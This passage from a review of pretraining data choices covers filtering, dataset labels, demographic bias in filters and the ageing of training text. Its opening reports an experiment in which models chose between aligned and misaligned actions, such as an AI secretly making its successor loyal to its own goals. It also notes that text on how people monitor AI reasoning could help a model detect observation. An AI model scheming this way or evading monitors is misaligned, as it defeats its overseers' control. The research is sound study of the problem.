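Deletion can also leave a model with nothing to imitate in a difficult situation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using text about AI. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to write as an AI assistant may copy the behaviour it has read about.

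The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. The team then had each model choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

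The team based the invented documents on one set of questions and kept a second set aside to test whether the effect would carry over to it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
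| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The result for the held-out questions is more convincing, because the team had written thousands of documents about each question in the other set. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

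Tice and colleagues note that the good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it. They resemble a rewritten text, which keeps a troubling subject and adds a reason not to imitate it. But the team added new documents and left the old ones unchanged, so the experiment supports giving models context but doesn't test whether labels or rewriting would provide it equally well. Adding good examples alone worked about as well as combining them with filtering.

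The method is also convenient when later uses are uncertain, because it works even when applied late in training. Adding the good examples only during the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. A developer could therefore try different sets of examples without repeating all of pretraining.

Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for filtering. The team tested behaviour by having the models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The models were too weak to be tested on long tasks. The good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

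Even this team would delete some text. Detailed descriptions of how people monitor an AI's reasoning, for example, might help a model work out when somebody is watching it. The team suggests adding good examples, rewriting some of the bad ones and filtering out the most harmful.

### Labels for other developers

Labels on a published dataset leave more of the choice to other developers, who can see the original text and decide what to use. The largest example here is *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of web pages from the company Essential AI. It has 24 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Olmo 3's corpus. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has labels in 12 categories that cover subject, type of page, difficulty and quality. Producing the labels took 512 processors about a week. Developers can use them to select text with a short database query instead of building a new classifier.

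The subject labels seem good enough for this. Selecting pages labelled as mathematics kept only 0.5% of the documents, but about 98% of the pages from a hand-checked list of mathematics sites. The company also further trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on different selections. A medical selection gave scores 8.6% higher than a good general web corpus did, and a mathematics selection came within 8% of the best specialised dataset.

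None of the 12 categories covers harm or offence, so someone making a children's storyteller could use the labels to select easy text but not to exclude abuse. The company also checked its labels against those of two commercial language models rather than people's judgements, so the models may share errors that the check would miss. One category is technical correctness, and a medical article that deserved a good mark in 2025 may be wrong by 2035. Labelling keeps the text, so somebody could run a newer labeller over it, which would be impossible if a filter had deleted it.

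Whoever designs the categories decides which distinctions later users can make. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) released a corpus of 200 billion tokens with labels for 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model had trouble distinguishing them. A moderation company that wanted only comments would have to label the text again.

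Within those limits, the labels were useful for different purposes. Wettig and colleagues found that the corpus needed more science, history and health for the 57-subject general exam, but more text about homes and hobbies, and many more tutorials, for a test of everyday common sense. Using the labels to rebalance the corpus for both raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. When they started with a strong quality filter, adding the labels raised the average from 54.2% to 56.2%.

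Two newer labels are more relevant to the problem of changing uses. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) added one for how long a document's information stays useful and another for how closely it is tied to a place or culture. They worked at Amazon on a private corpus that an ordinary quality score had already sorted into tiers. Training on only the timeless text from the second-best tier gave better results in reasoning and coding than training on the whole of the best tier.

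Keeping only text that applies everywhere also improved reasoning and coding, but made the models slightly worse on the general exam. Varshney and colleagues attribute the drop to lost knowledge of law, social science and regional history. A developer of a coding assistant would therefore choose the universal text, while a developer of a retirement adviser would need text about tax rules, which are local and change often. Labels let both developers use the same collection and select from opposite ends of the scale.

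Labels on a dataset help only people who can afford to train a model. A small company that downloads a finished model can't select different training text. It could still use harmfulness tags if the original developer had put them into the training text.

### Stating which uses are unsuitable

The makers of a dataset can also write a warning about the whole dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a standard set of questions for them to answer. One is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Another is whether anything about how they collected or cleaned the data might affect future uses, for example by leading to unfair treatment of some group.

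A datasheet can set specific limits on how data is used. *RedCaps* (2021), a collection of images with captions, comes with a datasheet that restricts it to non-commercial academic research. The datasheet rules out training models for commercial products, identifying people's faces, ages or ethnicity, and making moderation decisions that could get someone banned from a website. A company that read this before building a moderation tool would know to use other data.

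But the form can't make anyone think hard about which tasks a dataset is unsuitable for. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about satellite and aerial images, gives "N/A" as its answer. That may be a fair answer for a test with a narrow purpose, but it would be a poor one for a foundation model's corpus.

Even careful corpus makers can list only the uses they have thought of. For a large corpus, it may be more helpful to document whose writing it contains, as Rogers recommends, along with its dates, what the filters removed and who chose the labels. A developer with a new use in mind could then judge whether the corpus suits it.

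## Can one filter serve many uses?

A developer loses little by filtering a corpus once for all its products if the same filter suits a retirement adviser, a children's storyteller and a content moderator. If each needs a different filter, the developer has more reason to label the text, choose it for a particular purpose or keep nearly all of it.

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues compared many filters and many uses in one experiment. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the training text each time.

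### One change at a time

They started from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile, and did not apply the blocklist that C4's makers had used. For each model they filtered the text, removed a source or changed the pages' collection year. All the models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same examples for each task and tested it on the same questions, so a consistent difference between two models should come from the pretraining text.

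The toxicity filter deleted documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective, and the team tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. The quality filter used the classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which treated Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. The team also tested inverse filters, which removed the least toxic or the highest-quality text.

The table shows some of the results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of it. "Toxic output" is how often a base model continued a prompt with toxic text, so a decrease is an improvement. "Detection" averages four tests of recognising toxic text.

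| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Detection | All questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −2.2 |
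| Quality, strictest | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 | −6.7 |

A different filter did best in each of the last four columns. The strictest toxicity filter gave the least toxic output, and the mildest quality filter gave the best answers overall. The inverse toxicity filter was best for books. It also gave the best detection of any toxicity filter, although the strictest quality filter did about as well.

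### What a toxicity filter costs

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, but this probably overstates its benefit, because Perspective was used both to select the text to delete and to score the result. Filtering also made detection worse, mostly on two sets of hateful posts that people had written to fool automatic detectors. On the harder set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. On the other two tests, it fell by less than two points. The loss would matter to a moderator, who can already catch the crudest abuse with a simple word list and needs a model for the harder cases.

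A threshold of 0.5 looks like a better compromise. It gave two-thirds of the reduction in toxic output with about a third of the loss in detection.

The models trained on less toxic text also answered ordinary questions less well, and Longpre and colleagues note that they may have had less text to learn from. But what a filter removes seems to matter more than how much it removes, because three filters that kept roughly the same amount of text had different results. The toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered the average score by 2.0%. A quality filter that kept 73% raised it by 1.2%, and the inverse quality filter, which also kept 73%, lowered it by 3.1%.

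It is less obvious why removing the least toxic 8% of the text should help a model answer ordinary questions. Those pages may include many product lists and legal notices, which are not toxic but teach a model little.

Some of these differences are probably luck. The team trained only one model for each corpus because of the expense, and they publish two sets of scores for unfiltered C4. On one detection test, those scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a bigger gap than most of the filters produced. Using the other set of scores would shrink the rise in toxic output under the strictest quality filter from 9.6% to about 4%. The steady trend in question answering is harder to attribute to chance. As the toxicity threshold fell through its five settings, the change in performance went from +0.2% to −0.7%, −1.2%, −2.0% and −2.7%.

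### Quality filters and stories

The results for the mildest quality filter are good evidence that one filter can serve many uses. The questions fell into seven categories, including encyclopaedia, biomedical and common-sense questions. In six of the seven, this filter was the best of the quality filters or within about a point of the best.

Books were the exception, with a loss of 2.2% under the mildest filter and 6.7% under the strictest. All the book questions came from a single dataset, so this could be a peculiarity of that test. The result is still surprising, because books were among the filter's examples of good text.

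Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, offer a possible explanation. They rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, whose good examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and ran it on writing that people had judged in other ways. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and fan fiction. In opinion pieces from high school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points.

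They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. The filter's scores had little to do with the examiners' marks but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored far higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to include personal experiences. A filter like this could remove much of the web text that most resembles a story. It would not guarantee accuracy either, since reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores.

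Quality filters partly select for topic. Wettig and colleagues copied the mix of topics and formats that two quality filters produced, but picked documents at random within each category. This recovered some of the filters' benefit, though selecting individual documents had a much stronger effect. The tests used to tune a filter also affect which topics it favors. *QuaDMix* (2025) describes a method that tunes its selection to a chosen set of tests. With the tests its developers used, the method greatly increased the share of text on health and science and reduced the share on sports and computers, which would suit a medical assistant better than a tool for sports reporters.

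### Removing a whole source

The closest evidence on tax law comes from experiments with the Pile. Longpre and colleagues grouped its sources into nine types, removed one type at a time, and tested models trained on the rest on 27 sets of questions. The table again shows percentage changes.

| Source removed | Text kept | All questions | Biomedical | Academic | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
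| Court papers and patents | 91% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| Other academic papers | 87% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.3 | −2.5 |
| Books | 93% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −6.3 |
| General web crawl | 73% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −2.9 | −6.2 |
| Chat, email and subtitles | 99% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.5 | +2.6 | −3.7 |

Removing the legal text lowered performance by 0.6% on average, and some categories improved. But none of the categories covered law, and the legal text consisted of court filings, judges' opinions and patents rather than tax codes. The result therefore shows only that people asking about other subjects would hardly notice the removal, not that a retirement adviser could do without legal text.

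The biomedical result is a better guide to what the adviser might lose. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, as expected if a subject depends on its own specialised text. But removing academic papers slightly raised scores on academic questions, while removing the general web crawl lowered them by 5.9%. The web covers many school and university subjects well enough to replace the specialised source. A developer would have to test whether it covers pension rules equally well.

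The last row of the table shows why single figures can mislead. Chat, email and subtitles made up about 1% of the text, yet removing them appeared to lower scores on web questions by 3.7% and raise scores on academic ones by 3.5%. Such large effects from so little text are hard to believe. If changes of that size may be noise, the 0.6% for legal text can't be distinguished from zero. The web crawl's effect is more credible because scores fell in every category.

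None of these tests measures story writing or tax advice. The book questions test story comprehension, which is a different skill from writing one. The other tests all require a fact, a choice or a classification. The case for separate filters is weakest for the uses in Feldman and colleagues' original example, because this study did not test them.

The results do give a reason not to run one quality filter over every source. Biomedical papers, academic papers and computer code all received low quality scores, so a filter built for web pages could delete much of the specialised text that an expert product needs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large collection of openly licensed text, reports cleaning each source separately instead. For the web pages, this included a quality classifier with a threshold low enough to remove only the noisiest text.

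### Whose text the filters remove

A filter can also work well on average and badly for particular people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the blocklist that Longpre and colleagues left out of C4. The list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, but C4's makers used it to delete every document that contained any listed word.

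The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long document has more chances to include a listed word, so the blocklist is more likely to remove a novel than an advertisement.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics, which a retirement adviser or a historian might well need. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 of these and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents they read were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of subjects such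 as same-sex marriage.

The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that an automatic classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled as English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those labeled as English associated with white Americans.

These dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check texts picked out by the same kind of classifier. Among texts the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, the speakers recognised features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The 42% figure may therefore partly reflect what happens to pages about hip hop.

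But Deas and colleagues also used a different tool to look for grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All the features they tracked became rarer after the blocklist was applied. They also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep English associated with white Americans, particularly in text from social media or song lyrics. Their judges barely agreed on which texts were appropriate for a model to produce. Consulting the people who speak a dialect is sensible, but it may not produce one threshold that suits them all.

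Quality filters have a milder slant towards wealth and education. When Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, articles from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. The effects were modest. Scores were about one point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, and also about one point higher where home values were twice as high. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation in scores.

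Occupation and subject can matter more. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The table shows how often one widely used set of rules removed a page. These rules check features such as length, repetition and the number of symbols.

| Group of websites | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Law | 19% |
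| Financial services | 20% |
| Online shops | 40% |
| Women's fashion | 47% |
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Illustrators | 38% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |

Legal and financial pages were among the most likely to survive filtering, which helps the retirement adviser. The result is worse for anyone building a tool for illustrators. Fashion and shopping pages often list products beside pictures, so the text left after a crawl may make little sense. Deleting that text could be right for a general model but still remove a trade's vocabulary.

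Lucy and colleagues also found that filters meant to keep only English can remove English writing from countries where most people speak another language. Some of these filters treat each page as having only one language, so they may remove bilingual pages.

A newer audit suggests that changing the filter often changes which groups it affects most. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, then compared them on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7%. These are shares of already flagged sentences, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender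 people a filter would remove.

The list of sexual words also flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4% of them. A rate so close to 100% may come from a few repeated advertisements, so it is worth reading the sentences before drawing conclusions about the region.

Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. One such sentence, which a toxicity classifier had marked for removal, explained how a doctor examines a wart by scraping off a little skin. This figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. A sentence can also look more innocent than it is when read outside its document.

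All these audits covered English or mostly English text. A developer can't assume that filters disadvantage the same groups in Hindi or Arabic, where the word lists, classifiers and available text differ. The audits also measure what filters delete, but not how much worse a model becomes without it. If a filter removes a third of the pages in an already rare dialect, the effect on the model could be serious or barely measurable, depending on how much it can learn from the remaining pages.

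### What size and later training might change

The models from 2023 are small. The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues also found that toxic text improves detection, but it used even smaller models. A large model might learn to recognise abuse from the few examples that a filter misses.

For quality filters, the answer probably depends on size, as Mohri and colleagues found with the raw crawl. At ordinary training budgets, filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample. These are standard tests, so results might differ for models used for storytelling or moderation.

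Post-training makes the comparison even harder. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any attempt to correct it, but most people now use models that have been through post-training. If a developer can suppress abuse separately in each product, the toxic output column of the first table matters less and the detection column matters more. The team also drew this conclusion, and advised developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining.

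Li and colleagues' results support that advice, with some qualifications. They compared their approach with the plain-sentence labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed. On ToxiGen, the labelled model scored 18.99 for toxicity, slightly worse than the weakly steered 4chan model's 16.25, and was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A single corpus containing abuse could then serve both a moderator and a storyteller, as long as steering stays on for the storyteller.

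The evidence suggests that one filter can serve many uses when none of them needs the text it removes. A mild quality filter comes close to meeting this condition for factual questions. O'Brien and colleagues' narrow filter for dangerous biology also comes close, and they tested it on models more than four times as large as those used to test the quality filter. A broad toxicity filter doesn't meet the condition, because moderators need some of the text it deletes.

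### An experiment that includes the missing uses

A better test would start with the four uses in this dispute rather than with available question sets. Researchers could build seven corpora from the same web crawl. One would be lightly cleaned, one would be strictly filtered for toxicity, and one would keep all the text, with labels. The other four would each contain text selected for one use: retirement advice, children's stories, content moderation or historical research.

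They would train models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters three times each on every corpus, to see how much results vary by chance. With 20 tokens per parameter, the 42 training runs would need about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 11% of the operations used to train Olmo 3's largest model, and would cost perhaps $300,000 at the same prices.

Every model would then go through the same post-training for each of the four products. An accountant could check the answers to tax questions. Parents and children's editors could choose between pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote them. Moderators could label recent posts, including coded insults and posts in several dialects. Historians could grade explanations of what people believed at a given date.

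For each use, the important number would be

shortfall = score of the best corpus for that use − score of the shared corpus

The shared corpus could be the lightly cleaned, strictly filtered or labelled one. It would be good enough if its shortfall on every use were no larger than the usual difference between repeated runs. If the strictly filtered corpus passed, developers could filter once without worrying about moderators. If only the labelled corpus passed, that would justify the extra work of labelling. If all three failed at both sizes, a developer who didn't know the later uses would have to choose which customers to serve less well, or pay for more than one base model.

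## How fast training text goes out of date, and whether updating repairs it

A developer can choose a corpus carefully once and reuse it for every later model if training text stays useful for decades. But if the text goes out of date in a year or two, a good corpus may become a poor one before most of the products that depend on it exist.

Temporal misalignment is the loss of performance when a model is trained on text from one year and tested on text from another. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured it on eight tasks with dated examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on examples from one period, tested it on examples from others, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the number of points lost per year between training and test text.

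The rate of decline varied widely by task. The model lost 7.7 points a year at telling from a tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat, but only 0.3 points a year at guessing the rating that went with a restaurant review. People probably praised a meal in 2019 much as they did in 2013, while politicians tweet about whatever is in the news.

Some of the loss came from a change in each party's share of the tweets, not from changes in language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that had learned to predict "Republican" for ambiguous tweets would have made more mistakes on the 2020 data even if vocabulary had not changed.

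### Fine-tuning examples age faster than the corpus

Luu and colleagues varied the year of the fine-tuning examples, and in 2023 Longpre and colleagues also varied the year of the pretraining text. They built four versions of C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each. They then fine-tuned every model on each year's examples for five of the earlier tasks, so even the model pretrained on the oldest corpus could learn from examples of the test year before it was tested.

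The table shows the points lost for each year of the gap.

| Task | Gap between fine-tuning and test | Gap between pretraining and test |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the publisher of a news article | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summarising news | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Naming a politician's party from a tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Classifying names in tweets | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Naming the conference that published a paper | 0.24 | 0.23 |
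| **Average** | **2.84** | **0.41** |

If these averages held every year, a developer willing to lose two points could keep the same pretraining corpus for about five years but would need new fine-tuning examples after eight or nine months. This helps developers who want to select pretraining text only once, because fine-tuning costs less to repeat than pretraining.

Two findings are cause for more concern. Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove the loss caused by old pretraining text. That loss was only 0.08 points a year in a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, so it may grow with model size. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but developers now build models far larger than either.

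Models did worst on tests more recent than their corpus, but they also did worse on older ones. The models with text up to 2022 did less well on material from Barack Obama's presidency than models with earlier corpora. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same effect in three small models trained on crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The later the crawl, the worse the model predicted sentences from 2011 news articles, which many researchers still used as a general test of language ability. A developer who compared the three on that test would have chosen the one with the oldest text.

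Most research treats the gap between training and use as a defect to minimise, as Kocur notes, although historians' period models depend on it.

### How the web has changed since 2013

The best recent evidence on how text changes over time comes from *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), which examines three large corpora made from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Different teams filtered them in different ways, so a trend in all three is unlikely to come from one team's filter.

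Documents grew longer in all three corpora and became easier to compress. The mixes of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from those of 2013. The average document embedding also moved further from its starting point almost every year. Over a decade, this drift within a single corpus became about as large as the 2013 distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which were filtered by different groups.

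Some of this drift comes from changes in which web pages were collected, rather than in how people write. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl started collecting pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of different sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora, far more than the web itself changed that year.

AI-written text may also have sped up the drift, though it can't explain all of it, because the drift began years earlier. The share of such text estimated by an automatic detector was steady until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases that language models overuse, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Detectors make mistakes, but the phrase counts don't depend on a detector.

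These causes call for different responses. If a crawler now visits more online shops, a developer can reduce the share of shopping pages. New laws and new words require new text. If recent pages contain more machine-written filler, a developer may prefer some older pages.

### Predicting the future is harder than predicting the past

To see whether the drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each corpus. Every model had 411 million parameters and read about 8.2 billion tokens. Let L(s, t) be the prediction error of a model trained on text from year s and tested on unseen text from year t. Text from some years is harder for any model to predict, so the team subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year itself:

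excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The table shows why the subtraction matters, with invented numbers.

| Training year (s) | Test year (t) | L(s, t) | L(t, t) | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2024 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| 2024 | 2016 | 3.12 | 3.05 | 0.07 |

After the subtraction, the 2016 model loses about twice as much on 2024 text as the 2024 model loses on 2016 text. L(s, t) alone makes the 2024 model seem slightly worse on the other year's text because, in this example, the 2016 text is hard even for the model trained on it.

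The real models showed the same kind of asymmetry, with greater excess loss when an older model predicted newer text than when a newer model predicted older text. In all three corpora, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. Developers always face the direction with the greater loss, because they train models on existing text and their customers use them on text written later.

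Training on a single year of text is an extreme case. Most developers mix many years, which probably weakens the effect. The models were also small, and the experiment measured how well they predict web pages, not how many wrong answers a user would notice.

### Test results go stale too

Developers choose filters and data mixtures partly by test scores, so it matters whether those scores stay valid. Thomas and colleagues assembled 12 sets of dated test material, including medical questions, patents, court decisions and reports of software flaws. They ran 19 open models on this material (13 different models, plus versions of six of them that reason before answering) and grouped each model's scores by the year of the material.

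They then tried to predict each model's score for the following year. Averaging all the earlier years, roughly what an ordinary test score does, gave predictions that were off by 3.1 points on average. Using only the latest year reduced the error to 2.0 points. A forecasting program that looked for trends did only slightly better, at 1.9.

A one-point difference in accuracy can decide which model a developer picks. On the task of sorting scientific papers by subject, choosing by long-run average led to a Llama model in all 11 years tested, although a newer Qwen model was the best of the 19 in ten of them. Across the 12 datasets, choosing by recent results instead roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

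This part of the work is mostly about tests changing rather than models ageing, because each model stayed the same and much of the material was older than the models. Scores did not always fall on later material. Two versions of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, did worse on newer papers when matching citations to sources, but better on newer news articles in a set that ended in 2020.

### Whether to throw old text away

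At each cutoff date, Thomas and colleagues also pretrained one model on all the web pages up to then and another only on pages from the previous five years. They then tested how well each model predicted text from the following year. The model trained only on recent pages usually did better on general web text and medical papers. Neither model had a clear advantage on papers from arXiv, an online archive used heavily in physics, mathematics and computing.

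The latest year's results correctly predicted which corpus would be better the next year 97% of the time. With five-year-old results, the figure for general web text fell to 51%, no better than chance. Old results remained reliable for medical and scientific papers. A developer who tuned a web filter on an old test may therefore have good reason to tune it again, even if the filter worked well at the time.

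Recent examples also helped at the last stage of training. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw. Drawing all the training examples from the most recent year, instead of the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the following year's flaws by 2.6 points on average. This gain is useful when experts must label every example by hand.

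Even so, Thomas and colleagues don't advise developers to discard old text. They suggest sampling text less often as it ages, while keeping some from every period. This would suit the invented retirement adviser better than the historian, who may want more text from 1913 than from last year.

### Adding new text to an old model

Continual pretraining is further pretraining of a finished model on newer text. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new text overwrites what the model learned before. The usual protection is replay, which mixes some old text with the new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier experiment with models of up to 10 billion parameters in which a small amount of replay kept forgetting of the old text close to negligible.

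Luu and colleagues had been pessimistic about this kind of update because further pretraining on text from the test year helped their models far less than fine-tuning on labelled examples from that year. But their updates were small, and they judged them by specific tasks for which labelled examples could be supplied. A developer who doesn't know how a model will be used can't collect labelled examples for those uses.

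Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, ran the largest test of repeated updating covered here, *TiC-LM*. They divided Common Crawl into 114 batches, most of them about a month apart, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first batch, then updated it once on each of the 113 later batches. The longest runs used 440 billion tokens in total.

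Each update had a fixed budget of B tokens. If a is the share that goes to the newest batch, the rules for batch number t are

tokens from the newest batch = a × B

tokens from each earlier batch = (1 − a) × B ÷ (t − 1)

One version always took half of its tokens from the newest batch and split the rest evenly among the earlier ones, so at batch 101 each of the 100 earlier batches supplied 0.5%. Another version gave every batch an equal share, so by then the newest supplied only about 1%.

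For comparison, the team trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on everything available up to its cutoff. Training them took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the longest run of updates. The table shows prediction error on web pages (lower is better), relative to a model trained from scratch on pages up to July 2024. For the three updated models, the team also made the parameter adjustments smaller with each successive update, which reduces forgetting.

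| Method | Tokens | Older pages | Pages from the same date | Later pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Updates with half old text | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Updates with equal shares | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Starting again every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay of old text, the model forgot a good deal about older pages. When half the text was old, it remembered them about as well as the retrained models did, and it did better on current pages. Part of that advantage came from receiving new text at every update, while a retrained model could be almost two years old before the next one replaced it. Every method did much worse on later pages, so models will need further updates on any schedule.

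How much updating saves depends on what a developer would otherwise have done. When Li and colleagues gave updated and retrained models the same amount of text at a given date, the retrained models were better. Updating has an advantage because each new model builds on the tokens the last one was trained on. The retrained models also had a slightly higher average on 22 general tests, 50.6 against 50.1 for the best updated model.

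### Which subjects need old text

The same team tested the models on four narrower kinds of text. Two were answers from question-and-answer websites, one for mathematics and one for programming. The others were the manuals for NumPy, a numerical tool dating from 1995, and PyTorch, a machine-learning tool released in 2016. The figures are again relative prediction errors, on text from around the date of each model's latest training data.

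| Text | New text only | Half old text | Equal shares | Starting again every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.008 | −0.019 | −0.027 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Programming answers | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.057 |

Old text helped with mathematics and NumPy but did harm with programming answers and PyTorch. PyTorch is the clearest case, because web pages from before 2016 contain nothing about it. A proof from 2013 has not gone out of date, and the crawls up to early 2016 also happened to be especially useful for mathematics.

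Replaying old text mattered less for facts in Wikipedia. Models updated without replay still did well on facts that had not changed, probably because later web pages repeat them. Old text is most valuable when it contains something people have stopped writing about.

These results again make it hard to find one setting for every use. Training on a lot of old text could make a retirement adviser confuse expired tax rules with current ones, but it would benefit a mathematics tutor. *When to Review* (2026) proposes returning to individual passages when the model seems about to forget them and skipping those it still remembers. That might reduce the conflict between the two uses, but it wouldn't identify which tax rules have expired.

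Replay also requires the developer to have kept the old text. Li and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if some of it expires and the developer has to delete it.

TiC-LM measured change through prediction error because it found that tests of correct answers were too noisy to use at this scale. The experiment doesn't show how many out-of-date answers a difference of 0.05 in prediction error produces.

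### What one update gains and loses

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using educational web pages collected after each model's original cutoff, up to June 2025. A strict quality threshold left 6 billion tokens and a looser one left 40 billion. The researchers scored the models' answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

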